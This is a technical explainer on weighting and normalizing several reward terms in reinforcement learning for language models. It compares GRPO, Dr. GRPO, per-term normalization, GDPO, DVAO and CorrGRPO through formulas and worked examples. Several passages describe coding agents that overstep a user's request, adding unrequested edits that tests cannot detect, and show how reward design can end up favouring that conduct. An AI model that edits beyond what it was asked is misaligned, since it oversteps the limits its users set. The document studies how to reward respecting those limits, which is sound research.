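# Weighting and normalizing several reward terms when training language models

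## How several scores are combined into one training signal

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to tasks, a scoring procedure rates them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated responses more likely. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text, typically to improve reasoning, coding, tool use or instruction following.

Developers often train a model on more than one score, each called a reward term. A coding assistant may earn reward for passing tests and for a good rating of how well it followed the user's wishes, and lose reward for excess length or for editing files it should have left alone. Developers usually combine the terms by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. How much a term influences training depends on its weight, but also on how widely its score varies and on the point at which the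 training algorithm rescales the scores. This matters most when the terms rank responses differently, for instance when the response that finishes the task is not the one that respects the user's request.

### From a prompt to an update

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a math problem or a bug report, which the model attempts several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. After scoring, the algorithm converts each rollout's reward into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the optimizer raises (if positive) or lowers (if negative) that rollout's probability.

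The model attempts each problem several times so that it can learn by comparing successes with failures, which requires a group containing both. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain this with a problem that a model attempts eight times. If all eight attempts fail, there is no success to imitate, and if all eight succeed, there is no failure to move away from.

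Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, builds the advantage on that comparison. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. If $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

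with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Every token of the rollout receives the same advantage.

Suppose six of eight rollouts pass a check and score 1, while the other two fail and score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about 0.58 and each failing one about −1.73. Some software uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which shifts these figures by a few percent. With a single score, multiplying every reward by ten or adding five to each would leave the advantages unchanged.

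*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies the division by the standard deviation as a source of bias, because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which only subtracts the mean reward, so that $A_i=R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)$. It also removes a separate division by response length. According to Bay and Yearick's formulas for pass-or-fail rewards, a prompt that one rollout in eight solves produces an update 66% as large as one that half the rollouts solve under GRPO, and 44% as large without the division, other things equal.

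### What the scores look like

Most reward terms are verifier outcomes, judge scores or penalties. A verifier outcome is the result of an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests or the final answer matches the reference. It is usually 0 or 1, although some developers use the fraction of tests passed. A judge score is a graded rating. It may come from a language model given a written rubric or from a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two responses is better. A penalty is a negative term for an unwanted feature, such as excess length or an action that goes beyond the request.

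Real systems mix them. The KwaiKAT Team (2026), in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, describes a coding agent whose main term pays in full only if every test passes, including tests of behavior that already worked. Rule-based penalties cover matters such as malformed tool calls and repeated text. A judge model then checks the whole rollout against a rubric, asking for instance whether the agent tried to reproduce the bug before editing. (The team used PPO rather than GRPO.)

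These terms have no common scale. *ASTOR* (2026), a method for training on several coding tasks at once, gives a badly formatted prediction −0.1 and a correct one 1. In the tool-calling experiments in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the format score is 0 or 1, while the correctness score ranges from −3 to 3.

The scale of a judge's scores is partly arbitrary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reward models learn from comparisons, so only the rank order of their outputs is trustworthy, and the size of the gap between two scores has no inherent meaning. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) found that giving a rubric-guided judge of web pages a stricter prompt lowered the scores and spread them further apart but did not change the ranking of the eight models being tested. Rewriting a judge's prompt may therefore change how much the judge term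 counts, even if its weight stays the same.

Scores with the same range can also differ in spread, meaning how much a score varies between rollouts of the same prompt. A 0-or-1 outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the rollouts pass, the largest possible on that range. A judge that uses the same range but rates nearly everything between 0.7 and 0.9 has a much smaller spread. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to translate English into Japanese with one score for accuracy and one for readability. The model's averages before training were similar, at 0.66 for accuracy and 0.70 for readability, but the readability score varied consistently more throughout training. Spread can also change as the model improves. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports that reward terms differ in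 how fast they converge and where they level off, with format scores often reaching their maximum early.

The scores also differ in their errors. Verifier outcomes are consistent in principle, but the KwaiKAT Team found that bugs in its own framework had corrupted the results for roughly 6% to 7% of samples, in effect swapping passes and fails. A fix brought the rate below 1%. Even when tests run correctly, a wrong solution may pass or a right one may fail. The Qwen Team describes unit tests as covering only a small part of what the user intends.

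Judges can cover more of that intent but are somewhat less reliable. In the same web-page study, the judges ranked the eight models much as people did (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91), but they matched the human verdict in only 34% to 41% of 15,698 head-to-head comparisons. The head-to-head figure is probably more relevant to GRPO, which compares individual rollouts rather than averages over hundreds of tasks.

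### A bug fix with three scores

A coding agent asked to fix a bug without changing anything else may still change other code. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, use the term "over-editing" for a working repair that changes more code than the minimal fix requires. In one of their examples, a one-line change repairs an off-by-one error, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation and other handling that no test required. Both versions passed the same five tests. To measure over-editing, they planted small bugs in 400 working programs, so that the minimal repair was known in advance, and found it widespread even among strong models.

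A reward based on tests alone cannot separate the two repairs. A developer who cares about the second half of the user's request might therefore use three terms:

- $T$, a verifier outcome: 1 if all tests pass, 0 otherwise.
- $J$, a judge score from 0 to 1 for how well the rollout respected the user's wishes.
- $P$, a penalty: −1 if the rollout edits code outside the request, 0 otherwise.

The combined reward is $R_i=w_T T_i+w_J J_i+w_P P_i$. The table applies two sets of weights to three rollouts with made-up scores.

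| Rollout | $T$ | $J$ | $P$ | Total with weights 1, 1, 1 | Total with weights 1, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line fix | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| Working fix with 60 extra lines | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Small edit that misses the bug | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The one-line fix ranks first under both sets of weights, but the order of the other two rollouts depends on the weights. With equal weights, failing within the user's limits scores higher than succeeding by overstepping them, while the second set ranks overstepping higher. This order matters during training because the model often can't reliably produce a rollout like the one-line fix.

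A penalty that depends only on the size of an edit would sometimes penalize good repairs. Zhu and colleagues audited 100 passing repairs with unusually large edits. Of the cases they could decide, 82% contained unnecessary changes and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

*CROCODIL* (2026) presents a real training reward close to this example, except that it multiplies two scores where most developers add them. The first score gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for tests the old code already passed, and up to 0.4 for tests of the new behavior. The second falls as the model's edit grows relative to the one a human developer made:

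$$\frac{1}{1+0.33\,D_m/D_h},$$

where $D_m$ and $D_h$ measure the model's edit and the developer's (roughly, characters changed times lines changed). A complete solution of the developer's size earns 0.75. Returning the code untouched earns about 0.6, since it builds, passes every old test and has almost no edit to penalize. A complete solution with three times the developer's edit measure earns only 0.50. The reward thus ranks doing nothing above a working but bloated fix, a priority that is hard to see in the coefficients 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

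### Normalizing the sum or the terms

GRPO's formula takes one reward per rollout. With several terms, a developer has to decide whether to add them before or after the normalization.

Joint normalization adds first. Write $r_{k,i}$ for the score of rollout $i$ on term $k$, and $w_k$ for that term's weight. Then

$$R_i=\sum_k w_k r_{k,i},\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

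This is ordinary GRPO applied to the weighted sum. Liu and colleagues describe it as the default in recent work with several rewards, and say that researchers often adopt it without checking whether it suits that setting.

Per-term normalization standardizes each term within the group before adding:

$$z_{k,i}=\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)},\qquad A_i=\sum_k w_k z_{k,i}.$$

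Each standardized term has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one within the group, unless all rollouts score the same on it, in which case it contributes nothing for that prompt. Ichihara and colleagues proposed an unweighted version of this rule in 2025, and the visual-classification paper proposed a version for combining format and accuracy scores.

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) adds the weights and one further step. After summing the standardized terms into combined advantages, it subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, both computed over the batch of all rollouts for all prompts in the training step. This keeps the advantages from growing as developers add reward terms. Liu and colleagues report that training occasionally failed to converge without this step.

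The Dr. GRPO variant can also be used with several reward terms. Like joint normalization, it adds the weighted scores into a total $R_i$, but it then subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantage is $A_i=R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)$.

Of the two main rules, joint normalization needs only the total score, while per-term normalization needs each score separately. NVIDIA's *Multi-Reward Verification*, a documentation page for developers who build training environments, recommends returning both the total and the individual scores. Its example scores a weather query on three 0-or-1 checks: the right tool call, valid arguments, and no extra text. Two rollouts that each pass two checks but fail different ones would be identical to a trainer that reads only the total.

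The rules also apply the weights to different quantities. Joint normalization weights the raw scores, whereas per-term normalization weights scores already measured in standard deviations, so a weight of 0.5 on the judge means something different under each. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) argues that no weighting is correct in itself, because the right choice depends on what the developer intends the weights to apply to.

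### What "priority" can mean

A developer who wants user intent to take priority over passing tests could have at least three different quantities in mind.

The simplest is the nominal weight, the coefficient $w_k$ that the developer writes in front of a term.

The trade-off rate is the number of units of one raw score that offset one unit of another in the advantage. Within a group, every rule above produces an advantage of the form

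$$A_i=\sum_k c_k r_{k,i}+\text{constant},$$

where $c_k$ is the effective coefficient on the raw score. In the bug-fix example, $c_T/c_J$ is the number of judge points needed to make up for a failed test. Under joint normalization this is the ratio of the nominal weights, while per-term normalization first divides each weight by the spread of its term in the group. With joint normalization and weights of 1 and 0.5, the rate is two judge points per failed test. The judge's scale is only one point long, so no rating, however good, can make up for the failure on its own.

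The share of influence is how much of the variation in the advantage within a group comes from a given term. One way to calculate it is

$$s_k=\frac{c_k\operatorname{Cov}(r_k,A)}{\operatorname{Var}(A)},$$

which adds up to one across the terms. (A share can be negative if a term tends to move against the total.) Ichihara and colleagues use a related measure, the correlation between each reward and the advantage.

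Each term's share of the variance is harder to interpret when terms rise and fall together, because part of the variance then can't be assigned to any single term. Olaleye and colleagues used correlations from their tool-calling runs to estimate this part for a sum of scores standardized over the batch. It was 34% of the variance with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. The overlap was largely due to their reward design, which set the secondary rewards to zero whenever accuracy was not positive, but scores from a judge of user intent and a test suite may well overlap too.

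The three quantities can conflict within a single group. Suppose eight rollouts all pass the tests, under joint normalization with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The test term has the largest nominal weight, and a failed test would still lower the reward as much as losing two judge points. But the test term's share of influence is zero, so the judge and the penalty alone determine which rollouts the update favors.

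## What the formulas imply for the trade-off between terms

Each normalization rule gives every raw score an effective coefficient $c_k$. With scores measured from their group means, the advantage is

$$A_i=\sum_k c_k\,\bigl(r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)\bigr).$$

The ratio between two coefficients is the rate at which their reward terms trade off against each other. The coefficients' overall size determines how large an update one prompt receives compared with the others in the batch. Some methods change the ratio and others change only the size, but descriptions of a method do not always make clear which it changes.

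### Deriving the coefficients

Under joint normalization, the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, so

$$R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)=\sum_k w_k\,\bigl(r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)\bigr).$$

Dividing by the standard deviation of the total gives $c_k=w_k/\operatorname{sd}(R)$. Dr. GRPO skips the division, which leaves $c_k=w_k$. (Software adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The formulas here mostly omit it.)

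Per-term normalization divides each score by its own standard deviation, so $c_k=w_k/\operatorname{sd}(r_k)$. GDPO then standardizes the combined advantages over the whole batch. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) proves that this step preserves the sign of every advantage. Standardized terms average zero within each group, so the batch mean is already zero if all prompts use the same weights. The step therefore only divides every advantage in the batch by the same positive number, $b$.

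Two newer methods look different at first. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, start from the standardized terms and replace the fixed weights with weights that depend on spread:

$$\tilde w_k=\frac{w_k\operatorname{sd}(r_k)}{\sum_l w_l\operatorname{sd}(r_l)}.$$

A term that varies more within the group gets a larger weight, and they present this as strengthening the more informative signals. But the standardized score already has $\operatorname{sd}(r_k)$ in its denominator, and the two cancel:

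$$A_i=\sum_k \tilde w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{sd}(r_k)}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\bigl(r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)\bigr)}{\sum_l w_l\operatorname{sd}(r_l)}.$$

The numerator is the same as in joint normalization. Jiang and colleagues write the advantage in this form as a step in one of their proofs.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) explicitly keeps the same numerator and changes only the denominator. The new denominator is the square root of the sum of all the correlations $\rho_{lm}$ between terms, including each term's correlation of 1 with itself.

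| Rule | Coefficient $c_k$ | Trade-off rate $c_a/c_b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Joint normalization (GRPO) | $w_k/\operatorname{sd}(R)$ | $w_a/w_b$ |
| No division (Dr. GRPO) | $w_k$ | $w_a/w_b$ |
| DVAO | $w_k/\sum_l w_l\operatorname{sd}(r_l)$ | $w_a/w_b$ |
| CorrGRPO | $w_k/\sqrt{\sum_{l,m}\rho_{lm}}$ | $w_a/w_b$ |
| Per-term normalization | $w_k/\operatorname{sd}(r_k)$ | $(w_a/w_b)\times\operatorname{sd}(r_b)/\operatorname{sd}(r_a)$ |
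| GDPO | $w_k/(b\operatorname{sd}(r_k))$ | $(w_a/w_b)\times\operatorname{sd}(r_b)/\operatorname{sd}(r_a)$ |

Only per-term normalization, with or without GDPO's batch step, changes the trade-off rate within a group. The rate then varies from prompt to prompt and shifts as the model improves, whereas a developer using any of the other four rules can read it from the training configuration.

### Eight attempts at one bug

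Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the earlier bug fix, and only the tests and the judge score them, each with a weight of 1. Four attempts pass the tests and four fail. In each group, the judge gives two attempts 0.6 and the other two 0.8.

The totals are 1.6, 1.8, 0.8 and 0.6, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.51. Under joint normalization, the rollouts that pass with a judge score of 0.6 get a standardized score of (1.6 − 1.2) / 0.51 = 0.78. Under per-term normalization, the test outcomes have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the judge scores have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so each standardized score is +1 or −1.

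| Two rollouts of each kind | Joint | No division | DVAO | CorrGRPO | Per-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, judge 0.6 | +0.78 | +0.40 | +0.67 | +0.28 | 0 |
| Tests pass, judge 0.8 | +1.18 | +0.60 | +1.00 | +0.42 | +2 |
| Tests fail, judge 0.8 | −0.78 | −0.40 | −0.67 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Tests fail, judge 0.6 | −1.18 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −0.42 | −2 |

All five rules favor passing the tests with the better judge score and discourage failing with the worse one, but they differ on the two mixed cases. Joint normalization and the three rules that share its numerator make the model more likely to pass the tests with the worse judge score and less likely to fail them while respecting the user. Per-term normalization gives both mixed cases an advantage of zero, so neither contributes to the update. GDPO's batch step would rescale the advantages of 2 and −2 in the other two cases but leave the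 zeros unchanged.

The difference comes from the trade-off rates. With joint normalization and equal weights, it takes one full judge point to offset a failed test, but the judge scores in the two mixed cases differ by only 0.2. Per-term normalization has coefficients of 2 for the tests and 10 for the judge, so a 0.2-point difference offsets a failed test and the two cases tie. Joint normalization would also produce a tie if the judge had five times the weight of the tests. With per-term normalization, giving the tests five times the judge's weight would restore their priority.

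Which outcome is better depends on why the judge gave the 0.6. If the agent rewrote files the user had told it to leave alone, a developer might well want that score to cancel out a pass. But if the judge only disliked the variable names, per-term normalization has let a matter of taste offset a broken program. The formula doesn't account for the reason behind a score. It scales up the judge's closely spaced scores until they vary as much as the test outcomes.

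### Changing the size of the update

Multiplying every advantage in a group by the same factor does not change the preferences within that group, but it can still affect the trained model. For a single pass-or-fail reward and very large groups, Bay and Yearick show that GRPO in effect maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, where $p$ is a prompt's success rate, while Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate itself. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt, but they weight prompts differently during training.

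The same applies with several terms. Suppose tests and user intent conflict on some prompts and agree on others. If a rule shrinks the updates on the conflicting prompts, the model will learn less about how to resolve the conflict, even though the rule doesn't change the trade-off rate.

DVAO does this. Comparing denominators gives

$$A^{\text{DVAO}}_i=A^{\text{joint}}_i\times\frac{\operatorname{sd}(R)}{\sum_l w_l\operatorname{sd}(r_l)}.$$

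Jiang and colleagues prove that the factor never exceeds 1, and reaches 1 only if all the terms are perfectly positively correlated. In the eight-rollout example it is 0.51 divided by 0.60, or 0.85. For two terms whose weighted spreads are equal and whose correlation is $\rho$, the factor is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. That is 0.71 for uncorrelated terms and 0.5 at a correlation of −0.5, so prompts on which the terms tend to move in opposite directions get smaller updates than under joint normalization.

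The DVAO paper argues for its method over joint normalization on the grounds that large advantages make training unstable. It shows that the mean squared advantage under joint normalization is always at least as large as under per-term normalization with weights that add up to one. For two uncorrelated terms of equal weight, it is 1 under joint normalization and 0.5 under per-term normalization. However, the value for joint normalization is exactly 1 whenever the total varies, so it does not grow with the number of terms or their scale. GDPO's batch step also brings the mean squared advantage back to 1 on average over the batch. The result therefore compares joint normalization with per-term normalization without the batch step, and does not directly apply to the complete GDPO method.

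A further result concerns how a rollout's advantage would respond if one of its scores changed. Writing $z_{k,i}$ for the standardized score and $G$ for the number of rollouts in the group, DVAO gives

$$\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial r_{k,i}}=c_k\left(1-\frac{1}{G}-\frac{A_i\,z_{k,i}}{G}\right).$$

For per-term normalization, $z_{k,i}^2$ replaces the product $A_i z_{k,i}$. Jiang and colleagues take the overall advantage $A_i$ in this product as proof that DVAO adjusts each term's signal to how well the rollout did on all terms, which they call cross-objective regularization. The case for this is weak. Repeating the calculation for joint normalization gives $A_i^2$ in the same place, so the older rule also responds to overall performance. The optimizer treats advantages as fixed numbers, so the derivative doesn't affect the model's update and only describes what would happen if someone re-scored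 a rollout. The correction is also small, about 6% for a rollout one standard deviation from the mean with the 16 rollouts per prompt that they used.

CorrGRPO starts from an observation about joint normalization. If each score already includes its weight, the variance of the total is the sum of every entry in the table of covariances between the terms:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\sum_l\sum_m\operatorname{Cov}(r_l,r_m).$$

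This identity is exact for any group size and does not require the terms to be independent, so joint normalization already responds to correlation between them. Positively correlated terms make the total vary more, which shrinks the advantages, and negatively correlated terms have the opposite effect.

Hu and colleagues object that the term with the largest scale dominates this adjustment. In their example, four rollouts each have three scores. The first two scores are almost duplicates (correlation 0.98), while the third is nearly unrelated to them (0.11) but varies on a much larger scale. The third score's variance is 14.17, or 91% of the 15.55 under the square root, so the overlap between the first two has little effect. Replacing covariances with correlations removes the scales, and that overlap then has the largest effect of any pair.

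CorrGRPO corrects only the denominator. In the example, the square root falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so every advantage in the group becomes 1.70 times as large, but the third term's share of influence stays at 93%. Hu and colleagues say they intend to preserve the relative weights in the numerator, and they prove that the reward part of each group's gradient keeps its direction. CorrGRPO therefore does not stop a large-scale score from dominating a small-scale one.

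The new denominator also has side effects. Multiplying all rewards by ten has no effect under joint normalization, but it makes CorrGRPO's advantages ten times as large. When $K$ terms are uncorrelated within a group, the denominator is just $\sqrt{K}$, and CorrGRPO becomes Dr. GRPO divided by a constant. (Their training comparisons include GRPO and GDPO but not Dr. GRPO.)

A more serious problem arises when two terms are perfectly opposed. Suppose half the rollouts in a group pass the tests with a judge score of 0.6, and the other half fail with a score of 0.8. The correlation between the terms is −1, so the correlations, including each term's with itself, sum to zero. Hu and colleagues note that a small constant keeps the denominator positive in this case. In their code that constant is one millionth, inside the square root, which makes the denominator 0.001. The totals lie 0.4 above and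 below their mean, so the advantages are about ±400, compared with ±1 under joint normalization and 0 under per-term normalization. A single such prompt could outweigh the rest of its batch. Their agent-security runs avoid the problem because both scores are 0 or 1 and have equal weight. Perfectly opposed scores then give every rollout the same total, so the numerator is also zero.

### How closely the advantage follows each term

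Two theorems by Ichihara and colleagues concern influence rather than the trade-off rate. They give the correlation between each score and the advantage.

The first theorem covers joint normalization. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of term $k$, $\sigma$ that of the total, and $X_k$ the sum of term $k$'s covariances with the other terms. Then

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_k,A)=\frac{\sigma_k^2+X_k}{\sigma\,\sigma_k},$$

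which simplifies to $\sigma_k/\sigma$ when the terms are uncorrelated. The advantage follows the terms that vary most. They illustrate it with two simulated rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, which gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. The judge and the tests in the eight-rollout example have the same 1-to-5 ratio and so the same correlations. In concrete terms, the rollouts that pass the tests have an average advantage of 0.98, while those with the better judge score average only 0.20. The judge's share of influence is 4%, despite its equal weight.

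Dropping the division does not help, because dividing all advantages in a group by the same number cannot change a correlation. Ichihara and colleagues derive the same values for Dr. GRPO, and these values also hold for DVAO and CorrGRPO by the same reasoning.

Their second theorem gives the corresponding result for unweighted per-term normalization of $K$ terms:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_k,A)=\frac{1+Z_k}{\sqrt{K+Y}}.$$

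Here $Z_k$ is the sum of term $k$'s correlations with the other terms, and $Y$ is the sum of $Z_k$ over all terms. The formula no longer contains the standard deviations. If the terms are uncorrelated, $Z_k$ and $Y$ are zero and every term has the same correlation with the advantage, $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.71 for two terms and 0.58 for three.

Both theorems assume infinitely large groups, but the same algebra holds in a group of eight if one uses that group's own standard deviations and correlations. These quantities are noisier in small groups, so the balance between terms fluctuates more from one prompt to the next.

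The assumption that the terms are uncorrelated matters more. With exactly two terms it is unnecessary, because each term's only partner is the other one and $Z_1=Z_2=\rho$. Their correlations with the advantage are then always equal, at $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. (At a correlation of −1 the terms cancel out completely. In the English-to-Japanese translation runs by Ichihara and colleagues, the correlation between accuracy and readability was negative but stayed far from that point.)

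With three or more terms, overlap between some of them makes their influence unequal. In the three-score example from Hu and colleagues, per-term normalization would give each near-duplicate a correlation of 0.90 with the advantage and the independent score 0.53. The three shares of influence would be 39%, 39% and 23%. This would remove the dominance of the large-scale score, but the near-duplicates would together have 77% of the influence. A developer who adds a second test-based score, such as whether the code runs without errors, may therefore reduce the judge's share without changing its weight.

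Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment can be wrong when priorities are unequal, as with safety and style, and leave weights to future work. Adding weights to their calculation is straightforward. For uncorrelated terms, per-term normalization makes the share of influence

$$s_k=\frac{w_k^2}{\sum_l w_l^2}.$$

A term's influence is proportional to the square of its weight. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 give 78%, 19% and 3% of the total influence, so a judge term with half the weight of the test term has a quarter of its influence. This formula applies only when every term varies within the group.

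### When a score changes scale

Per-term normalization removes the effect of a score's units. Ichihara and colleagues prove that replacing any score $r$ with $ar+b$, where $a$ is positive, leaves every advantage unchanged, because subtracting the mean removes $b$ and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $a$. They also show that under GRPO and Dr. GRPO such a change can reverse the ranking of two rollouts.

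In the bug-fix example, suppose the developer switches the judge from a 0–1 scale to a 0–10 scale and forgets to adjust its weight. A rollout that passes the tests with a judge score of 6 now totals 7, while one that fails with a score of 8 totals 8. Under joint normalization, the failing rollout now ranks above the passing one, reversing their order on the old scale. Multiplying the judge's scores by any factor above five would reverse it too. Under per-term normalization, the change of scale has no effect on the rollouts' advantages.

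This invariance is useful when the scale of a score is arbitrary, as it often is for learned reward models, but harmful when the developer has used the scale to express a priority. For that reason, *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025), which trains robot controllers on several reward terms, avoids standardizing each term separately. It subtracts each term's mean and then divides all terms by one common number, which preserves the ratios between them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, warns that blindly normalizing every term removes the priority given to correctness.

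A compromise is to measure the spread of each term once and keep it fixed. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a method that standardizes each term with a mean and standard deviation estimated from a reference set, clips extreme values, and then adds the terms. If $s_k$ is the fixed standard deviation of term $k$, the trade-off rate for scores within the clipping limits becomes $(w_a/w_b)\times(s_b/s_a)$. This removes differences in scale while keeping the rate the same for every prompt and throughout training. The paper justifies fixing the statistics on the grounds that statistics computed during training fluctuate sharply while the model is changing fast.

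Ichihara and colleagues tried a similar scheme for translation, with constants estimated from one year's data. Neither this scheme nor their per-group method led the model to trade accuracy for readability, and they concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. They also note that the constants may not carry over between domains, because the spread of scores depends on the kind of text. For one model, the standard deviation of the accuracy score was 0.047 on speech and 0.093 on social media, so constants that suit one may be off by a factor of two on the other.

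Under joint normalization, changing a term's weight sometimes has no effect. If only one term varies within a group, the total's standard deviation is $w_k\operatorname{sd}(r_k)$ and the weight cancels out, so a term meant to have a small effect produces full-size advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this for language-model agents that received an extra reward for making predictions. In groups where every attempt failed the task, the size of the normalized signal showed no trend as the coefficient varied over a tenfold range, and training collapsed at every setting.

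### Different scores, same advantage

Liu and colleagues base their case for GDPO on another problem with joint normalization, which they call reward collapse, where groups with different combinations of scores get identical advantages. Their simplest example has two rollouts and two pass-or-fail terms of equal weight, so each rollout totals 0, 1 or 2. Ignoring order, the two totals can form six different pairs, but joint normalization produces only two results. Both advantages are zero if the totals are equal; otherwise, the higher-scoring rollout gets a fixed positive advantage and the other gets its negative.

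The pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2) therefore give the optimizer the same signal. Liu and colleagues argue that the second should produce a stronger signal, because the better rollout satisfied two requirements instead of one. Per-term normalization makes it twice as strong. They also counted the distinct sets of advantages for larger groups and for more terms. Per-term normalization preserved many more than joint normalization, while dropping the division from joint normalization added only a few. *LightningRL* (2026) uses a similar measure, the "Collapse Ratio", which is the proportion of pairs of rollouts within a group whose advantages are almost equal, and reports that per-term normalization lowers it substantially.

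Whether a collapse matters depends on what was lost. The table below compares two rollouts, A and B, under three rules with equal weights. Each entry is the size of the advantages. (The figures in the GDPO paper are 0.71 and 1.41 where this table has 1 and 2, because it uses the other common formula for the standard deviation.)

| How A and B differ | Joint | No division | Per-term |
|---|---|---|---|
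| A passes one check that B fails | ±1 | ±0.5 | ±1 |
| A passes two checks that B fails | ±1 | ±1 | ±2 |
| A passes one check, B passes the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's judge score is 0.1 higher | ±1 | ±0.05 | ±1 |
| A passes the tests, B's judge score is 0.2 higher | ±1 | ±0.4 | 0 |

The first two rows show the collapse that Liu and colleagues describe. Joint normalization always gives ±1 when one of two rollouts is better, so it discards the size of the difference, and no choice of positive weights can recover it. In both cases the optimizer still favors A over B, so the lost information affects only how much this prompt counts relative to others.

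Per-term normalization recovers part of that information. In a group of two, it counts how many terms favor A but ignores the size of each difference, so a judge score that is 0.1 higher has the same effect as a passed check. Dropping the division preserves these sizes, but in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling runs, a model trained that way never learned the required format.

The tie in the third row has a different cause. Giving two checks equal weight treats passing either one as equally good, so the result is zero. Per-term normalization produces the same tie. Unequal weights would break it under all three rules.

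In the last row, per-term normalization gives the same advantage to a rollout that passes the tests and one that the judge slightly prefers, while joint normalization distinguishes them. The eight-rollout example also loses a distinction under per-term normalization, which produces three distinct advantages where joint normalization produces four. A higher count of distinct advantages therefore doesn't guarantee that a rule has kept the distinction a developer cares about.

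In another example from Liu and colleagues, three rollouts each total 1, with scores of (1, 1, 0) on the first term and (0, 0, 1) on the second. They state that per-term normalization would produce nonzero advantages here, but with equal weights the advantages are all zero. Each second score is 1 minus the first, so the standardized scores are opposites and cancel. The same happens in any group where two 0-or-1 terms add up to 1 in every rollout.

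Per-term normalization can give different values to rollouts with equal total rewards when the terms have different spreads. Suppose each of four rollouts can earn one point for passing the tests and one for staying within the user's request. One does both, two pass but overstep the request, and one fails the tests but stays within the request. Joint normalization gives +1.73 to the rollout that does both and −0.58 to each of the others. Per-term normalization gives +1.58 to the rollout that does both, −0.42 to each of the two that overstep, and −0.73 to the one that fails the tests.

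The two no longer tie: a rollout that passes the tests but oversteps the request now ranks above one that stays within the request but fails. This is because three of the four rollouts passed the tests while only two stayed within the request, so the test scores have the smaller standard deviation and get the larger coefficient. The developer did not ask for this order. If two had passed and three had stayed within the request, with one still doing both, the order would be reversed.

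## What small worked cases show about solved tasks, rare penalties and noisy judges

As the model improves, the number of rollouts that pass the tests or stay within the request changes. This shifts the balance between two reward terms during training, even if the developer keeps the reward weights fixed. Small groups of rollouts with made-up scores are enough to show how large the shift can be.

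### How the pass rate shifts the balance

In a large group with pass rate $p$, test outcomes have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Per-term normalization divides by this number, so the standardized scores of a pass and a fail differ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Each failure counts for more as failures become rarer. The normalized gap between a pass and a fail is 2 when half the rollouts pass, 3.3 at a pass rate of 0.9 and 10 at 0.99. If the judge's standard deviation stays at 0.1, the difference in judge score needed to offset a failed test rises from 0.2 to 0.33 to 1.0.

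Small groups limit this effect. With eight rollouts, the gap peaks at 3.02, when one rollout differs from the rest, and a gap of 10 requires one failure in a hundred rollouts. Small groups also often contain no failures. At a pass rate of $p$, the probability that all $G$ rollouts get the same result is $p^G+(1-p)^G$, which Bay and Yearick call the silent-group rate. When $p$ is 0.99, this happens in 92% of groups of eight, and the tests contribute nothing in those groups.

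The table below combines the two effects. It assumes that the tests and the judge each have a weight of 1, that every prompt has the same pass rate, and that the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 in every group and are uncorrelated with the tests. The last three columns give the tests' share of influence, calculated here over all groups in the batch rather than within a single group.

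| Pass rate | Groups of eight with both outcomes | Tests' share, per-term | Tests' share, joint | Tests' share, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 36% | 53% | 89% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 46% |

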